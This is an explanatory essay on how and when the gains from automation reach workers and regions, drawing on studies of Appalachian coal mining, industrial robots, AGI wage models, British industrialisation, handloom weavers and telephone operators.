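# When and where the gains from automation arrive, and what the delays mean for the politics of AI

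## How the gains from automation reach people

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. It has come in waves, including the powered machinery of the industrial revolution, the computer, the industrial robot and now artificial intelligence (AI). Automation usually raises a country's total income, because the country can produce more with the same labour, but the extra income does not reach everyone at once. Some places and workers wait decades for a share, and some never get one. Researchers have studied both these delays and how people vote and protest in the meantime.

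Coal mining in McDowell County, West Virginia, shows that the gains from automation can arrive far from where the losses fall. In the 1950s coal companies there brought in the continuous mining machine, which tears coal from the face and loads it in one operation. *Coal Mechanization and Migration from McDowell County, West Virginia, 1932-1970* (Myers, 2001) cites a *Fortune* magazine estimate that mining a ton of coal cost $5.28 with hand loading, $3.79 with loading machines and $3.16 with the continuous miner. At Coalwood and Caretta, the Olga Coal Company slightly raised the output of its two main mines between 1950 and 1955 while cutting their underground workforce from 1,032 to 608. Mining jobs in the whole county fell from 15,812 in 1950 to 7,118 in 1960, and its population fell from 98,887 in 1950 to 50,666 in 1970. Weak coal markets caused some of these losses, especially after 1955,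 but they cannot explain the earlier job cuts at the Olga mines, where output rose.

The saving of about $2 a ton went to coal company owners and to people who bought coal or steel made with it. They lived all over the country, and most of them gained very little. *Fortune*'s figures are costs at the mine, so how companies and customers divided the saving is unknown. Some of the gain stayed in the coalfield. In a 1950 deal, the miners' union accepted more machines and far fewer jobs in return for better pay and conditions for the remaining miners, according to *Coal Mine Mechanization*, an entry in e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia.

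### Jobs, prices, shares and taxes

A machine that takes over a task reduces the demand for the people who did it, which economists call the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises sales and incomes and so increases the demand for labour in work that machines do not do. This is the productivity effect. Either effect can be larger, so a place that automates need not end up like McDowell. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020) followed French manufacturers from 1995 to 2017. Firms that invested in modern machinery, including automation, went on to employ more people, including unskilled industrial workers, and the effect grew over time. Wages at these firms did not change, and their competitors lost jobs.

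French industries as a whole gained jobs from such investment only if they faced import competition, which suggests that much of the job loss at competitors fell on workers in other countries. A later paper by the same team, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), found that French districts with more of this investment gained both jobs and wages. Firms also invest when they expect to grow, so the local result alone could mislead. The firm-level work handles this problem better because it also isolates investment prompted by productivity gains at foreign machine makers. The job gains therefore go to workers at the firms that expand, usually near the plant and over several years, and not necessarily to the people whose tasks the machine took over.

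Lower prices reach many more people, because anyone who buys the product benefits. That includes a laid-off miner, though cheaper steel makes up for little of a lost wage. How soon prices fall depends on competition. A firm with few rivals can keep the saving as profit, as *Automation and Taxation* (2021) points out. Over the long run, firms seem to have kept little. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in US business since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. That figure is an average over every kind of innovation, and it doesn't show how evenly the other 98% was distributed.

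Profits and share values can move fastest, because investors bid up shares in expectation of future earnings. A narrow group owns most of the shares. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% of US corporate equities and mutual funds in early 2026, down from 21.2% in 2002, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The poorer half of households held 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. Shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports.

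People without shares can still gain if they live near people who have them. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, compared US counties with more and less stock wealth after the market rose. They estimate that an extra dollar of stock wealth raises a household's spending by about 3.2 cents a year. Seven quarters after a rise, counties with more stock wealth had added jobs and payroll in local services and home building, but not in industries that sell to other regions. If automating a factory raises share prices, a waiter in a rich suburb several states away may therefore gain, even as waiters near the factory lose customers.

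A country can consume more in total while its poorest workers consume less. In one scenario of the theoretical model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by about 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less because their labour income falls and they own almost nothing that rises in value. The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism requires only that ownership be as uneven as it is in the Federal Reserve's figures.

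Taxes are the one channel that can carry gains to people who have neither the new jobs nor the shares. This channel is likely to be slow, because incomes, sales or property values have to rise first, and then a government has to decide to spend the revenue on the people or places that lost. In the United States, taxes can also pass on losses, because local governments depend heavily on property and sales taxes. *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) largely confirmed an earlier study's finding that in regions facing growing Chinese imports, house prices and business activity fell, tax receipts followed, and local public services shrank. A town in that position loses jobs and then part of its schools budget, just when more of its residents need help.

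### Gains that come late, go to others or never come

Regional lag is the delay between a technology's gains reaching the first places to benefit and reaching other places. Temporal lag is the delay between a technology's adoption and a given group of people becoming better off because of it. The two can end at different times. When the Peerless Coal Company in McDowell County closed its mine in 1960, having never bought a continuous miner, many of its men moved to Columbus, Ohio, and found work with the Joy company, which built much of the machinery that had put miners out of work. For a man who did well at Joy, the temporal lag had ended, while the regional lag continued in McDowell County.

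Many migrants' gains came late. Myers draws on a 1970 study of West Virginians in Cleveland, most of whom had trouble finding work at first and later earned more than people who had stayed behind. Only about 5% of those who settled in the suburbs had been skilled workers before they left home; most learned their trades in the city. The comparison somewhat overstates the gains from migration, since the people who left were mostly young.

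A place can also recover even if the workers who lost their jobs do not. Suppose a county loses 2,000 of its 10,000 jobs to machines, and fifteen years later a hospital and a software firm have brought the total back to 10,000. If graduates from elsewhere hold the 2,000 new jobs, the county's employment figures show a full recovery, but none of the dismissed workers is better off. Researchers need records that follow individuals to distinguish this from a gain that reached the dismissed workers late, because regional averages can look the same in both cases.

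For others the gain never arrives. Myers (2008), in *Deindustrialization and the decline of community in the coalfields*, reports that the people who stayed in McDowell County had poor job prospects and little industry besides coal, and that poverty rose significantly. Higher output did not rescue them. Paul Rakes writes in the state encyclopedia that West Virginia at the start of the twenty-first century produced more coal than ever, with fewer miners than ever. Advice to be patient is reasonable when a gain is merely late, but it would have been useless to a miner still in McDowell in 1990.

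### Exposure and local labour markets

To study these delays, researchers need to measure exposure, which is how strongly a technology stands to affect a place, occupation or person, for better or worse. They can rarely count machines town by town, so most regional studies compute exposure from the mix of industries a region started with and the change each industry went through nationally or abroad. This is called a shift-share measure.

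Suppose the number of robots per thousand workers rises by 50 in car making and does not change in any other industry. A region with 20% of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 0.20 × 50 = 10, and a region with 2% has an exposure of 0.02 × 50 = 1. If the number changes in several industries, researchers do the same multiplication for each and add the results.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applies this to industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable machines that can do several manual tasks, such as welding and painting, without an operator. A loom does not count, since it has one purpose. The paper subtracts the robots an industry would have added just by growing. If car makers start with 20 robots per thousand workers and output grows by half, 10 more would only keep pace, so a rise of 60 counts as 50. The paper takes the rise in robots from five European countries rather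 than from the United States. It takes each region's job mix from 1970, before the robots came. Both choices guard against confusing cause and effect. A slump in Detroit, for instance, could change how many robots American car makers buy and also destroy jobs directly, but it would hardly affect robot purchases in Sweden.

On this measure, many parts of the country had exposure of under 0.7 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, while parts of Texas and the industrial Midwest had between five and ten. These figures are predicted from each area's mix of jobs because there are no local counts of robots. As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that exposed areas have more firms that install and program robots.

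Comparing exposed regions with others measures only the difference between them, so it misses gains that reach both, such as cheaper cars and higher dividends. In the robot study, including those shared gains roughly halves the estimated loss of employment per robot.

The regions in such studies are usually commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* explains how its statisticians draw them. To measure the link between two counties, they add up the commuters in both directions and divide by the smaller county's workforce. If 300 people commute one way and 100 the other, and the smaller workforce is 4,000, the link is 0.10. A computer joins the most closely linked counties first and, in the current method, stops when the remaining links average below 0.023. The 1990 version has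 741 zones, of which 722 cover the mainland United States.

Counties are too small for this purpose because people cross their borders to work. Metropolitan and similar urban areas leave out 61% of counties, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, and those are mostly rural ones, where a single mine or mill may be the whole economy. Commuting zones cover every county, but some of the groupings are odd. A preliminary 2020 version put San Diego with three counties near Lake Tahoe, nine hours away by car. For the 1990 zones, an expert moved badly placed counties by hand, which probably improved the map but left no written rules for others to follow.

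### Why import competition serves as a comparison

Much of the best evidence on local losses comes from trade, especially the growth of Chinese exports. The Loop's *How trade matters for political outcomes* describes the global impact of that growth as far exceeding that of any other change in trade flows. Trade closely resembles automation in that consumers everywhere get cheaper goods while the losses are concentrated where the affected industry is located, and researchers measure both with the same shift-share method. Researchers can also tell the two apart, because trade and automation affected different industries. Within US manufacturing, Acemoglu and Restrepo find a correlation of −0.39 between an industry's adoption of robots and its growth in Chinese imports. That correlation is based on only 13 industries, but it suggests that robot studies are not just picking up the effects of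 trade.

Automation and import competition affect production differently. Car making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products adopted the most robots, and their value added grew by 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007, even though robot adoption was associated with falling employment. Textiles, and paper and printing, adopted few robots and shrank, partly because of imports and offshoring. A factory that automates may still pay property tax, buy from local suppliers and employ a smaller staff, while one that closes because of imports does none of this. Using trade studies to judge the local damage from automation may therefore overstate it, at least where the automated plant stays open. Governments can respond to imports with tariffs, but a tariff on foreign goods doesn't stop a domestic plant from replacing workers with robots.

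### Legitimacy and backlash

Economic loss can weaken legitimacy and cause backlash, two political effects that are easy to confuse. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that an economic or political order deserves their support, even when a particular outcome hurts them. Backlash means votes, protest or policy demands directed against a change or those blamed for it.

Job losses from automation can provoke backlash, weaken the system's legitimacy, or do neither. Suppose three miners lose their jobs to the same machine. The first thinks the union bargained fairly for him, so he looks for other work and still accepts the system. The second joins the backlash by campaigning to unseat his congressman, but he accepts the result when he loses. The third decides that the company, the union and the government arranged the outcome among themselves, so he stops voting and moves away. The system has lost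 legitimacy with him, but a count of protest votes would include only the second miner. A county with little visible anger may therefore have many people like the third.

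## What economic models predict about who gains first

How long a loss from automation lasts, and who gains in the meantime, depends on how the rest of the economy adjusts. Economists study this adjustment with models, which describe a simplified economy in equations. A model's predictions follow from its assumptions, such as how easily people move house or how quickly prices fall. Because the model cannot establish that these assumptions hold in West Virginia or anywhere else, it is important to know which assumption produces each prediction.

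### Machines, tasks and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo based their study of industrial robots on a model in which making a product requires a fixed set of tasks. Robots can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the others. As technology improves, robots can do more of the tasks, and firms use them wherever a robot costs less than a worker.

Suppose a product needs ten tasks, with ten workers on each, and wages are the only cost. If a machine takes over two tasks, the firm needs 80 workers instead of 100 to make the same amount. This displacement effect is the same size whatever the machine costs, but the productivity effect depends on the cost. If the machine costs 90% as much as the workers it replaces, the firm's total costs fall by only 2%. If it costs 20% as much, they fall by 16%. To employ 100 people again, the firm has to sell 25% more. A price cut of 16% could achieve that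 for many products, but a cut of 2% would for almost none.

Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers are the most likely to harm them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's equations support this conclusion because a larger cost saving increases the productivity effect but leaves the displacement effect unchanged. Some of the new demand for labour appears in other industries, where customers spend what they have saved.

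Total output can rise while wages fall. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, so it falls whenever that share shrinks proportionally more than output per worker grows. In an economy that produces $100,000 per worker and pays 60% of it in wages, the average wage is $60,000. If automation raises output to $105,000 per worker and cuts labour's share to 55%, the average wage falls almost 4%, to $57,750, while owners' income rises 18%, from $40,000 to $47,250 per worker.

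Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain in *Automation and New Tasks* that firms have the opposite effect when they create tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which raises both labour's share and the demand for workers. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. In their model, new tasks do not necessarily arrive as fast as machines take over old ones.

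Economic models that compare an economy before and after a change don't show when the steps in between happen, but their order is still fairly clear. A firm saves on wages as soon as the machine runs. Customers gain when competition forces the price down, and workers elsewhere gain when customers spend the savings. New tasks usually take longest to appear, because someone has to think of them and others have to learn to do them.

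### Why a local loss may stay local

In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each region consumes only what it makes, so the gains and losses from its robots fall on the same people. When regions trade, the gains spread across the country, while the displaced workers all live near the automated factory. Those workers spend less, so local shops and builders need fewer workers too.

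Migration should spread such a loss. If people leave a town until its unemployment rate falls back to the national average, the town ends up smaller, but its remaining residents are no worse off than people elsewhere. The migrants compete for jobs in many other places and lower wages slightly in each. Cheap labour should also help by attracting employers to the town.

Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, found that Americans moved quickly and in large numbers after a regional shock, but that lower wages brought back only some of the lost jobs. House prices also fell sharply, so wages bought almost as much locally as before. A worker earning $40,000 who takes a 5% pay cut loses $2,000, but if his annual rent falls from $12,000 to $10,200, he is only $200 worse off and has little reason to leave. Migration therefore seems to respond mostly to unemployment, since cheaper rent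 helps much less when a worker has no wage. A homeowner who wants to leave may still be stuck, because his house has lost value and houses in prosperous cities have not.

Expensive housing in those cities is a second obstacle. Lawyers and janitors both used to have a reason to move to the New York area, where they earned considerably more than in poorer regions. Ganong and Shoag (2016) argue that limits on housing supply have reduced the gain from moving for less-skilled workers, who are more sensitive to housing costs. A janitor who would earn $8,000 more but pay $10,000 more in rent stays where he is, while a lawyer who would earn $40,000 more and pay $20,000 more for housing still moves. The people who can spread the loss by moving away are then mostly those who were already doing well, and incomes in different regions stop converging.

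Even heavy out-migration can fail to restore a region's employment rate if jobs keep disappearing. A region where 60 of every 100 adults have work might lose 2% of its jobs each year while 1.5% of its adults move away. After fifteen years, a fifth of the adults would be gone, yet the share of those remaining who have jobs would have fallen to about 56%. Migration would have prevented a much larger fall, but jobs would have disappeared faster than people left. A region could absorb a single closure more easily than an industry that automates a little more every year. Studies of Chinese import competition can help settle how many people actually move.

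### Why some transitions take a generation

Workers can also escape a loss by changing occupation, and how many do so affects how long the economy takes to adjust. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compare the electrification and assembly lines of the early twentieth-century United States with the information and communication technologies that spread there after 1980. They use census data on men aged 16 to 64 to measure how far workers moved into the occupations each technology favoured.

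After 1900, employment in manufacturing-intensive occupations rose quickly. Men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21% larger. After 1980, wages in ICT-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but relative employment there did not grow until after 2000. Almost all the growth came from men under 30, whose response was 124% larger than older men's. Slow adoption of computers can't easily explain the delay in employment, because it would have delayed the wage rise too.

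The paper's explanation is skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a technology needs differ from those most workers already have. Adão and colleagues score occupations by their mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. By that measure, a typical job outside manufacturing in 1900 was quite similar to a factory job, while a typical job in 1980 was much less similar to an ICT-intensive one. The scores for 1900 rely on task data from a much later period, because no comprehensive records exist for the earlier one.

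In one model, people choose their skills when they enter the labour market. If older workers can't move into the occupations that automation favours, those occupations stay short of labour and their wages rise further. The higher wages lead more young people to train for them, and the economy adjusts as these entrants replace retiring workers. Workers who already have the right skills therefore gain first. Their wage advantage shrinks as trained entrants arrive, and later generations benefit through higher average wages.

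When its parameters are set to match the ICT episode, the model implies that people already working before 1980 could expect to miss about half of the total adjustment in their lifetimes. In the manufacturing version, they missed almost none of it. If older workers could switch occupations moderately well, the welfare loss from the slow transition would be about a third smaller. Retraining that lets older workers choose skills again also speeds up the adjustment. The model fits both episodes closely, but only by assuming a very large difference in how easily older workers could move. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that their task scores may not explain all of that difference.

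Young workers can lose more from automation than older ones. In *Missing Routine Work*, Duncombe (2024) studied West German workers as computer-controlled machines spread through factories in the 1980s. She compared earnings in more and less routine manual occupations before and after 1980. Among men aged 25 to 30, those in occupations with a routine share 19 percentage points higher, roughly the difference between a locksmith and a welder, lost about 4% of their annual earnings relative to those in the less routine occupations. For men aged 45 to 50, the loss was about 1%. The youngest women showed no comparable loss, though the data on women are weaker.

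These results do not contradict the generational model, because Duncombe's young men were incumbents. They had already trained for a trade and had decades left to suffer from that choice. In the model, the people who escape are entrants who choose their skills after the technology arrives, and a 27-year-old welder was as late for that as a 50-year-old.

Adão and colleagues leave open whether AI will resemble ICT or early manufacturing. But their model suggests that if few older workers move in the first years into the occupations that AI favours, the rest of the transition will probably be slow as well.

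### Small savings for many, large losses for a few

Automation can create a serious political problem even when its total gains exceed its total losses. Suppose automation in one industry saves each of 100 million households $100 a year, while 100,000 workers in three regions each lose $50,000 a year. The households gain $10 billion a year in total, twice the $5 billion the workers lose, but each worker loses 500 times as much as each household gains.

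A household that saves less than $2 a week may never notice, and is unlikely to connect the saving with a robot, but a worker who loses $50,000 knows what happened, and so do his neighbours. If the workers are divided equally among the three regions and each region has a million households, a region saves $100 million on its shopping and loses about $1.7 billion in pay. A tax of $50 per household would replace everything the workers lost and still leave the average household $50 ahead, but that transfer doesn't happen through the market alone.

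Now suppose prices fall five years after the jobs disappear. By then, the workers have lost $25 billion and households have saved nothing. Americans will have voted in at least one presidential election and two congressional ones. If the workers' losses continue, households' cumulative savings exceed them only after ten years, when a worker who was 55 at the start is 65. If all the workers find equally good jobs after five years, the savings exceed the losses after seven and a half.

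The delay looks much less serious in a standard cost-benefit calculation. If the gains and losses are added up indefinitely at an interest rate of 5%, the gains are about 1.6 times the losses instead of twice. The calculation would still favour automation, though some of the losers would retire or die before the country as a whole came out ahead.

Who gains first also depends on why prices fall late. If the machines take five years to work well enough to save any money, nobody gains in the meantime. But if they save $10 billion a year from the start and firms with few rivals keep prices unchanged for those five years, shareholders receive $50 billion before customers receive anything. Most of that would go to the richest tenth of US households, because they own most of the shares. In this second case, the country's total gains exceed its losses every year, so national income figures would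 show no delay.

### When machines can do almost every task

In the models described so far, people always have other work to go to. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens if AI systems can eventually do every task that people can, which is their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do more demanding tasks as computing power grows.

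They also doubt that new tasks will always rescue workers. A new job such as writing prompts for AI combines things people have long done, including deciding what they want, drafting a request and judging the answer. A machine that could do each of these could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

In their model, wages depend on whether labour is scarce relative to capital. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers, and K the amount of capital, measured in units that each do the work of one worker. Labour earns more than capital as long as

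K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that point, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin and earn the same return. In one of the paper's illustrations with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as the share goes from 83% to 91%. A long period of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that further automation is safe for workers.

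Saving and investment have the opposite effect, since more capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it. They take the AGI dates in their simulations from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who in May 2023 expected AGI within 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | What machines become able to do | What happens to wages |
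|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

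The most important assumption is whether there is an upper limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If there is, machines reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If some tasks always remain beyond machines, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the paper's parameters, faster automation increases wage growth up to the point where machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse even though some human tasks always remain.

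These thresholds are illustrations more than forecasts. The 18% figure assumes that capital produces half its own value in output each year. If it produced 30%, the same formula would give 8%. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and lose their scarcity value after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. In their model, automated research could also raise wages along with other incomes, and wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Slower automation would also help workers, but the lost output would grow over time.

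Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any task given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, though people may still do it too. People may also keep some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. But no wage can rise above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If a computer can do an hour of a designer's work for $30, for example, the designer can't earn more than $30 an hour.

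Under these assumptions, wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages themselves stay above zero because computing power always has other valuable uses and so never becomes free. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, while computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴ in total, which would make people's contribution negligible. But his figure for all existing computers is only about 10²¹, far below the combined total for billions of brains. The result describes a distant limit and gives no date for reaching it.

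Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a group of workers set up a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they would earn what they earned before. If AI had pushed wages below that level, moving people into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can.

The argument holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land, energy and buildings, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. This largely explains why Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. Their workers start out with a large stock of machines that makes their labour valuable, and lose that advantage when machines can do everything. In their model, the wage under full automation equals what it would be with no automation at all. In Restrepo's starting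 point, workers have no help from machines to lose. Neither result rules out a fall from today's wages.

Some workers can also lose a lot even when the total rises. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough can remove a group's work at once, and a group that loses its last protected task takes an immediate pay cut. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do would earn temporarily high wages, so people in similar jobs could fare very differently for years.

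Who ends up poor depends on who owns the capital, and neither model determines ownership. Korinek and Suh's main model has one representative household that receives all wages and capital income, so its total income grows even as its wages collapse. Real households that live on wages would have no capital income to make up the loss, and they could also lose political leverage once the economy no longer needed their work. Restrepo mentions two remedies, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

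## Historical records of wages, occupations and productivity

Economic models can predict the order in which the gains from automation arrive, but not how many years each step takes. Economists estimate those delays from old censuses, wage books and price lists. British records cover more than a century of industrialisation, long enough to show whether a worker lived to see the gains. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because war, bad harvests and rapid population growth affected Britain in the same decades as the new machines.

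### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared British output per worker with the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow at all. Over the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

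Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce. Industry needed mills and machines, and the growing towns needed houses and streets. Employers could rarely substitute between labour and capital. He estimates that if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, the economy would use only about 2% more capital per worker. The return on capital therefore rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth.

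Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment came from owners, who saved about 20% of profits and 14% of land rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. This is an early case of the race between technology and capital accumulation that Korinek and Suh describe for AI.

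Allen's model reproduces the timing of the turn, although he set it up with income shares from only two years, 1770 and 1860. When he removes population growth from the simulation, the pause almost disappears. When he holds technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, both the growth and the rise in inequality disappear. The model leaves out the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846, and Allen suggests that they were incidental. The model's good fit can't establish that, because a model in which war and expensive bread held wages down might also produce one slow period followed by a fast one, and the British industrial revolution provides only one case for testing the two explanations.

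### What a British wage could buy

Historians largely agree on how much money British workers earned on average, but disagree about prices. Charles Feinstein's price index gives the 12% rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840, while Gregory Clark's 2010 estimates give 46.5%, which would mean that wages did not lag behind output overall.

Much of the disagreement is about bread. Clark estimated its price from wheat prices because he suspected that the quality of loaves had declined. Allen prefers shop prices because the law defined the quality of a standard loaf. Clark first assumed that bread took 18.5% of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Feinstein's figure for bread and flour was about 30%, and Clark later moved close to it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, review the dispute and side with Allen on most points.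 Allen adds that an earlier version of Clark's series also contains a pause, though a milder one.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepts Allen's wages and prices but disputes the output figures. He calculates that Allen's method gives a rise of 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and newer estimates of national output give almost the same result. The table shows his figures, with the first two columns set at 100 in 1770.

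| Year | Output per worker | What average earnings could buy | Labour's share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 59% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 59% |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 65% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 60% |

On these figures, workers waited for gains mainly because there was little to share. Output per worker rose by only 16% in the first fifty years. Earnings fell well behind output per worker after 1820 but had nearly caught up by 1850.

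Crafts also finds no long fall in labour's share of national income, whereas Allen finds that it fell from about 60% to about half. They differ because they used different prices. Wages can be measured against the prices of what workers make, which is the comparison that matters to employers, or against the prices of what workers buy. Cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than food. Measured against the prices of British products, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker. Profits did take a larger share of national income, but mostly from landowners.

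Foreign customers also received some of the gain from Lancashire's machines, before many people in Lancashire did. Britain exported a great deal of cloth, and the price of its exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840. Allen and Crafts disagree about who received the gains, but in both accounts an average worker in 1830 could buy little more than one in 1770.

### The handloom weavers

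Cotton weavers benefited greatly from automation at first, because the machines replaced spinners. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. People still had to weave the cheap, plentiful yarn by hand, and by Crafts's figures a weaver's weekly pay rose from 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1770 to 23 shillings in 1805.

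Weavers' pay then fell to about 8 shillings in 1820, and by 1830 it was back at 6 shillings and 3 pence. A weaver born in 1770 would have earned the most at 35, and at 60 he would have made the same money as weavers did in the year he was born. Acemoglu and Johnson cite evidence given to Parliament that a weaver's weekly earnings in 1818–25 bought little more than a third as much food as in 1797–1804.

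The number of handloom weavers kept growing while their pay collapsed. It rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and did not start to fall until after 1831. It then dropped to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. The damage would not have shown up in a count of jobs for about 25 years.

Handloom weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when factories employed 11,000 weavers, fewer than one for every twenty handloom weavers. The timing therefore only partly supports Acemoglu and Johnson, who attribute the weavers' losses mainly to the power loom. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so newcomers crowded into it and probably pushed pay down before power looms were common.

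The depression of 1825–27 then made things worse. Near Colne, in east Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 19 in 1825 and less than 12 in 1826. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes how the depression badly damaged the weavers' way of life in that area, which never fully recovered. Crowding, power looms and the depression hit the same families, so the wage records don't show how much each reduced earnings.

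The regional lag was short, because Lancashire had many of the handloom weavers and gained many of the mills. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851. Farm wages in the north of England also rose relative to those in the south between 1770 and 1860, according to work by Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda that Acemoglu and Johnson cite. But sewers and clean water did not keep pace with growth, and epidemics spread.

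The lag in time was much longer. The British cotton industry employed about 366,000 people in 1820 and 371,000 in 1850, even though 200,000 handloom jobs disappeared. But the new factory jobs went largely to women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Factory pay averaged about 10 shillings a week in both 1806 and 1820. Some weavers stayed at their looms because they hated factory discipline, but until the 1820s the mills had few places for them. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that workers could not legally bargain together, and that fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832.

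Better jobs did appear elsewhere. Crafts reports that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 9% to 15% of all families. These totals do not show whether any weavers or their children were among these families.

### The telephone operators

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed individual workers after a machine took over their job. In 1920, American telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job. Over the next twenty years, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators in over half of its network with mechanical switches, which callers controlled by turning a dial.

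Smaller cities usually changed over all at once, within minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated these cutovers from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. Because cities changed over in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare the change among young women in a city after its cutover with the trend in similar cities that still used operators. National changes, such as more girls finishing high school, affected both groups and so largely cancel out.

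AT&T's companies did not choose cities at random, and the comparison would be misleading if they had automated first where the labour market was already changing. This is less of a worry than it is for the weavers, because employment, marriage and school attendance had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before automation.

To learn what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the usual methods of matching census records don't work well for them. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website to trace 16,253 of the 96,183 operators in their 1920 data to 1930. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not changed over, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

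Telephone operators whose city had automated its switching were less likely to be operators ten years later, and less likely to be working at all. Those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older women were especially likely to leave the workforce. Many operators would have left anyway, since turnover reached 40% a year. The loss was greatest for women who had wanted a career as an operator, at a time when few jobs offered women a career.

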